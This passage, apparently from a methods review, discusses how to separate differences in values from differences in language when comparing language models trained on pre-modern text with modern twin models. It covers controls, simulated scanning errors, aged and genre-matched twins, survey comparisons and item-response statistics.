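| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 | +3.8 |
| Talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 | +1.1 |

TypewriterLM trails GPT-2 XL by 12 points when the questions use modern wording, but by only 1.2 points when they use old wording. An evaluator who used only the modern questions would have badly underestimated TypewriterLM.

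The rewriting also changed some of the content. In the paper's example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The rewritten set is also smaller, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same questions. But if the rewritten questions were just harder or easier, all the models should have moved in the same direction. Instead, the modern models got worse and two of the three period models got significantly better, which is good evidence that familiarity with the wording matters. The third period model, Talkie, showed no statistically significant change.

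A negative control can also expose a false effect of date. The training text for an earlier model of Liu's effectively ended in 1644, and the model's surprise rose at exactly that year. But Liu had used one chronicle for events up to 1644 and another for later events. The later chronicle also covers 1616 to 1643, so he could compare both books on the same years. On those years, the model's surprise relative to a modern model was 1.27 in the later chronicle and 1.04 in the earlier one, so the rise came from the change of book. An evaluator who takes old opinions from sermons and modern ones from newspapers should look for the same opinion in both sources and compare the scores.

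### Questions with known answers

If a test finds no difference between two models, it may just be insensitive. To check, the evaluator can include questions on which historians have documented what the writers of the period thought. Some should cover views they shared with modern writers, such as that theft is wrong, and others should cover clear disagreements. The disagreements serve as positive controls, which are cases where a difference is known to exist and a working test should find it. If the test misses them, it can't show that the models agree about anything else.

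Positive controls rule out an insensitive test, but language could still affect the answers to the contested questions. Well-documented opinions also tend to have well-known wordings, which a model may have memorised.

Yakura and colleagues ran a small check of this type on their probability measure. For twelve items, they attached sentence endings to the wrong beginnings, and the average surprise under Talkie rose from 6.6 to 7.8 bits per token. The measure therefore responds to whether an ending fits its subject, but the check doesn't show that it responds to stance.

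A more convincing control is to create a known difference. Liu trained one model on text up to 1840 and another on the same text plus later material, mostly the court records of the next five reigns. The additions made the text 2.7 per cent longer. The two models' surprise differed by at most 2 per cent in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. In the 1820s, where the added records begin, surprise was 7 per cent higher for the model trained without them.

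An evaluator could do the same for values by adding a few thousand pamphlets against caning to a copy of the training text, training a second model on it, and checking whether its score on caning falls while its score on divorce stays the same. This would also show how much text a detectable change requires.

Two training runs on identical text produce slightly different models, so the evaluator needs to know how much scores vary between runs. Liu trained the 1840 model twice, and the runs stayed within 3 per cent of each other in every decade. The models were small, with 294 million parameters, and each took about four hours to train on a single graphics processor.

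*Chronologic* proposes an experiment on manners that would need positive controls. A researcher would measure how the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, country or genre stated in the prompt. For instance, officially disreputable behavior might already have been normal in fiction. But *Chronologic* concludes that no model it tested scores well enough to provide a firm foundation for this experiment.

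### Comprehension before opinion

To check that a model understands a question about whether a teacher was right to cane a pupil, the evaluator can first ask it who struck whom and why. Only questions that both models understand in both forms of language should count towards the value comparison. This rules out misreading as the cause of a gap, but the wording may still influence how a model answers a question it understands.

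Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) used a related filter in *ChronoCulture*, a benchmark of changing attitudes. They asked six modern models to predict how people in a given country had answered a survey question. For each model, they kept the 75 per cent of question and country combinations on which its undated prediction came closest to the answers from at least one survey year. This makes sense for testing whether models know how attitudes changed. A similar filter would harm a study of a period model's own values by removing the questions on which the model's opinions are furthest from the surveys. Comprehension questions should therefore have factual answers that don't depend on opinion.

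Form can also change whether a model gives a usable answer at all. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which compares questionnaires in Chinese and English, tests this separately from changes in the answers themselves by counting the items a model answers in only one of the two languages. Suppose a period model gives usable answers to 30 questions only in old form and to 10 only in modern form. If form made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand tests. Averages over the usable answers would then cover different questions in each form, so the evaluator should compare only questions answered in both.

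### Adding scanning errors step by step

If some of the test passages come from scans, the evaluator can damage clean versions of them by increasing amounts. *Scrambled text* (2024), a study of OCR correction, produced training text at nine average character error rates, from 10 to 90 per cent. A test of values needs lower rates, perhaps 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent, because few usable collections have error rates of 50 per cent or more.

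The type of error matters as well as the rate. *Advancing Post-OCR Correction* (2024) found that, with enough data, artificial errors drawn from the error patterns of real OCR worked best for training correction models. It also notes that different OCR systems make different kinds of errors, so the evaluator should copy the errors of the system that transcribed the passages.

Suppose the gap between the models is 1.05 bits on clean text, 1.00 at a 2 per cent error rate and 0.70 at 10 per cent. If the passages in the study have an error rate of about 2 per cent, scanning errors in the test text can explain very little. This check does not measure the effect of scanning errors in the training text, which affect the period model before the test begins.

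### A twin trained on artificially aged text

To test how the form of the training text affects a model, the evaluator would have to train a third model with the same architecture and computation as the first two. Its training data would be the modern twin's web text, respelled by the rules of the period, with scanning errors added at the rates measured in the period corpus. This aged twin would learn modern opinions from text that looks old.

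In the invented example, the period model averages 1.20 bits over the two forms and the ordinary twin averages 0.15, a difference of 1.05 bits. If the aged twin averages 0.45, old spelling and scanning errors in training account for 0.30 bits of that difference. The other 0.75 could come from attitudes, genres, subject matter or phrasing.

An aged twin can reproduce only the features of old text that a program can safely imitate. Old spelling and scanning errors are fairly easy, though the program would need to vary the spelling by date because Talkie's corpus covers a century. Having a language model rewrite billions of words in Victorian prose would risk changing the opinions in the text as well as the style.

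Uniform ageing misses the effect of old spelling or bad scans being more common in texts that take a particular side, as may happen in real archives and could be true of the Polish periodicals. To imitate this, the evaluator could age 80 per cent of the texts that approve of a practice and 20 per cent of those that disapprove, then repeat the experiment with weaker links between ageing and approval. These experiments would show how strong the link has to be before a model's verdict depends on spelling. Liu and colleagues used the same idea with Bible translations, where they controlled how strongly content predicted style.

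An easier first step would be to give moral questions to the models that Levine and colleagues trained on three transcriptions of the same old texts. But this would not show the effect of old spelling or phrasing, because all three transcriptions share them.

### Matching the genres

If Talkie's makers disclosed the mix of text types in its corpus, researchers could train a modern model on the same mix, since all those types still exist. If Talkie differed much less from this genre-matched twin than from the web-trained twin, much of the original difference would come from the mix of genres.

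Matching texts by genre can't make old and modern genres equivalent. A newspaper of 1890 printed sermons, serial fiction and letters that a modern newspaper would leave out, and its writers came from a narrower part of society. Any gap that remains after matching could reflect these differences. Genre matching also doesn't correct for spelling or scanning errors, so it works best together with artificial ageing.

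### Comparing with dated surveys

All the checks so far compare models with each other. A dated survey can instead show whether any of the people surveyed held views like the model's. Talkie matched the oldest polls on five of eight questions, but this was weak evidence, partly because the comparison only counted which side had the majority.

Saha and colleagues show that the most common answer to a survey question often stays the same even when opinion shifts. Their benchmark has 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair covers the same question asked in the same country in two different years. Among the pairs where opinion had shifted, 68.2 per cent had the same most common answer in both years. For example, the share of people in Bangladesh who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1 per cent in 1996 to 38.9 per cent in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common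 answer. Conversely, the most common answer changed in 8.5 per cent of the pairs where opinion was stable.

They therefore compare the full distributions of answers with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far respondents would have to move along the answer scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For a period model, the evaluator could draw several hundred answers to each question and compare their distribution with the poll's. The spread of a model's answers isn't the same as disagreement in a population, but comparing distributions at least distinguishes a poll result of 51 per cent from one of 90.

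A modern model told to answer as if it were an earlier year can't replace the survey. Saha and colleagues asked models to predict opinion in pairs of years between which it had shifted. In 80 to 87 per cent of pairs, the predictions for both years were closer to the actual results from the same one of the two years.

An evaluator also can't tell from surveys why a model agrees with them, since a model that condemned out of habit would match many polls. Ranke-4B is better suited than Talkie to a comparison with surveys because its cutoffs are 1939 and 1946, so some of Gallup's polls fall within the years its training text covers.

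### Items that behave differently

A few badly worded questions can produce a large average gap. In psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, this problem is called differential item functioning. An item shows it if people in two groups who have the same underlying level of what the test measures still tend to answer the item differently.

Suppose a test of strictness about courtship includes the statement "A young man may make love to a lady in her mother's parlour". Around 1900, *make love* usually meant flirting or courting. A period model might well approve and a modern model disapprove, even if both were equally strict.

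A test without this problem has measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the standard definition:

$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\,g)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

The distribution of the answer $X$ at a given underlying level $\xi$ should be the same in every group $g$. Otherwise, comparing two groups' scores is not valid.

Language models' questionnaire scores often change with the wording of the items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which translating an item changed scores by 5 to 20 per cent. It also reports that some models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, which raised their scores by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. A questionnaire for period models should therefore include reversed versions of its items.

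To look for differential functioning, psychometricians often use a model in which the probability of a positive answer depends on the respondent and the item:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

In a test of ability, $\theta_i$ is the ability of respondent $i$ and $b_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$. In a test of values, $\theta_i$ could be permissiveness, and $b_j$ would be high for acts that few respondents approve of. An item functions differently if its $b_j$ differs between groups.

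Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied this to translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave 102 language models 250 maths problems in 11 languages and ranked the problems by difficulty in each language. The standard deviation of a problem's rank across languages averaged 48.5 places, ranging from 2.8 for the most stable problem to 91.8 for the least stable. They used the quarter of the problems with the most stable ranks as anchors to put the languages on a common scale, then tested whether each remaining problem became unusually hard or easy compared with its English version. They traced the instability to particular problems rather than to whole languages.

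If old wording raises approval equally on all items, this method won't detect the shift, because approval of the anchors rises too and no item stands out. The crossed design would catch it. The method also needs many respondents, and there are only a handful of period models. A thousand answers from Talkie still come from one respondent. Simpler item-by-item comparisons, such as those in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, are therefore more realistic. The paper warns that these comparisons are not conventional differential item functioning, because they don't adjust for an underlying trait.

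The third difficulty is that a real disagreement about one subject looks just like a faulty item. If two models differ by about 1 bit on most items about courtship and by 4 bits on one, either that item's wording is misleading or the models' values differ most there. The evaluator can check by rewording the item. If replacing *make love to* with *court* brings the gap down to 1 bit, the phrase was the cause. Deleting the item without this test could remove the most important finding.

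### Treating questions as a sample

The evaluator usually wants to draw a conclusion about moral questions in general, not just the ones on the list. A mixed-effects model does this by treating the items as a sample from a larger set:

$$s_{mfi}=\beta_0+\beta_1M+\beta_2F+\beta_3MF+u_i+v_iM+w_iF+\varepsilon_{mfi}$$

$M$ is ½ for the period model and −½ for the twin, and $F$ is ½ for old form and −½ for modern form. If the invented scores are the averages, $\beta_1$ is 1.05, $\beta_2$ is 1.35 and $\beta_3$, the interaction, is −0.3. The random effects $u_i$, $v_i$ and $w_i$ let each item $i$ have its own general level of approval, its own gap between the models and its own response to form, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise.

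The term $v_i$ has the largest effect on the uncertainty. Suppose the gap between the models varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 2 bits. With twelve items, the average gap has a standard error of about 0.58 bits, so a gap of 1.05 bits could plausibly be due to the choice of items. With forty items, the standard error is 0.32 bits, and the choice of items is an unlikely explanation. Writing five versions of each of the twelve questions gives sixty scores, but they still cover only twelve subjects. An analysis without $v_i$ would treat these scores as more independent than they are and could greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

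Yakura and colleagues fitted statistical models with random effects for items, but their data were participants' guesses rather than the language models' verdicts. Even the full analysis generalises only to other questions. Because it includes only one period model and one twin, it can't show whether a model trained on other old books would give similar results.

### Correcting too much

People express values through language, so some adjustments for linguistic differences remove the effect under study. An evaluator therefore can't reliably adjust for every linguistic difference and count whatever remains as the difference in values.

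Suppose, in another invented example, that a period model calls gambling a vice or a sin in 40 per cent of its answers and the twin does so in 5 per cent. An evaluator who compares only answers with the same vocabulary will find that most of the gap disappears. It would be wrong to conclude that the difference was merely one of language, because calling gambling a vice is a way of condemning it. The attitude affects the choice of word, and the word affects the score:

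- attitude → choice of word → score

Controlling for the word blocks this path. Spelling usually lies outside it, so correcting the spelling is much safer.

A similar problem arises in educational testing. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to find words linked to differential item functioning (DIF), in which equally able test takers from different groups perform differently on the same item. Many of the words it found in 42,180 school test items belonged to topics the test was designed to include. Removing them would have made the groups' results look more alike by testing less of the subject.

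An evaluator can usefully ask what a writer of the period would write differently after changing their mind. A Victorian who came to approve of gambling would stop calling it a vice but would still write *shew*. The evaluator can therefore correct for *shew* but should not correct for *vice*. Genre is less clear, because someone who no longer objected to gambling might also stop preaching about it. The evaluator should report the gap with and without matching for genre, and treat the difference between the two results as unresolved.

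### What published studies have checked

No published study of a period model appears to have run the full crossed design on moral questions. Luo and colleagues compared old and modern wording in both period and modern models, but they asked no moral questions and used no twin. *Chronologic* scored Talkie and its twin on the same answers, though nearly all the right answers come from period texts. talkie-lm offers the twin on the model-sharing site Hugging Face specifically for controlled comparisons. Liu tested the same passages in two sets of conventions and trained matched models, but he studied knowledge of events.

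Yakura and colleagues screened their questions for readers of both periods and compared Talkie's verdicts with dated polls. For future work, besides the twin, they suggest a series of models with different cutoffs, and questions in a normalised style. No one seems to have published morally neutral controls, an artificially aged twin or a genre-matched twin.

A period corpus may also contain later opinions by mistake. These would make a period model look more modern and could hide a real difference in values. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss leaked social values, because finding them requires eliciting and judging specific answers.

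The table gives the most that an evaluator could conclude from each pattern of results.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The models differ only when each is tested in its own form | The language of the test explains the gap |
| The models differ in one form but not the other | They respond differently to that wording, perhaps because one misunderstands it |
| They differ in both forms, and equally on morally neutral items | One model has a general leaning towards one verdict |
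| They differ in both forms but not on neutral items, and the aged twin scores like the period model | Spelling or scanning errors in training can explain the gap |
| The gap survives the aged twin but disappears with matched genres | The mix of genres can explain the gap, including the opinions typical of each genre |
| The gap survives all these checks and appears on most items | The models probably learned different stances on these questions |
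| The period model's answers also match the distributions in surveys from its own period | Its stances resemble those of the people surveyed, on those questions |
| The models don't differ, but the positive controls work | Any difference is too small for this test to detect |
| The models don't differ, and the positive controls fail | The test supports no conclusion |
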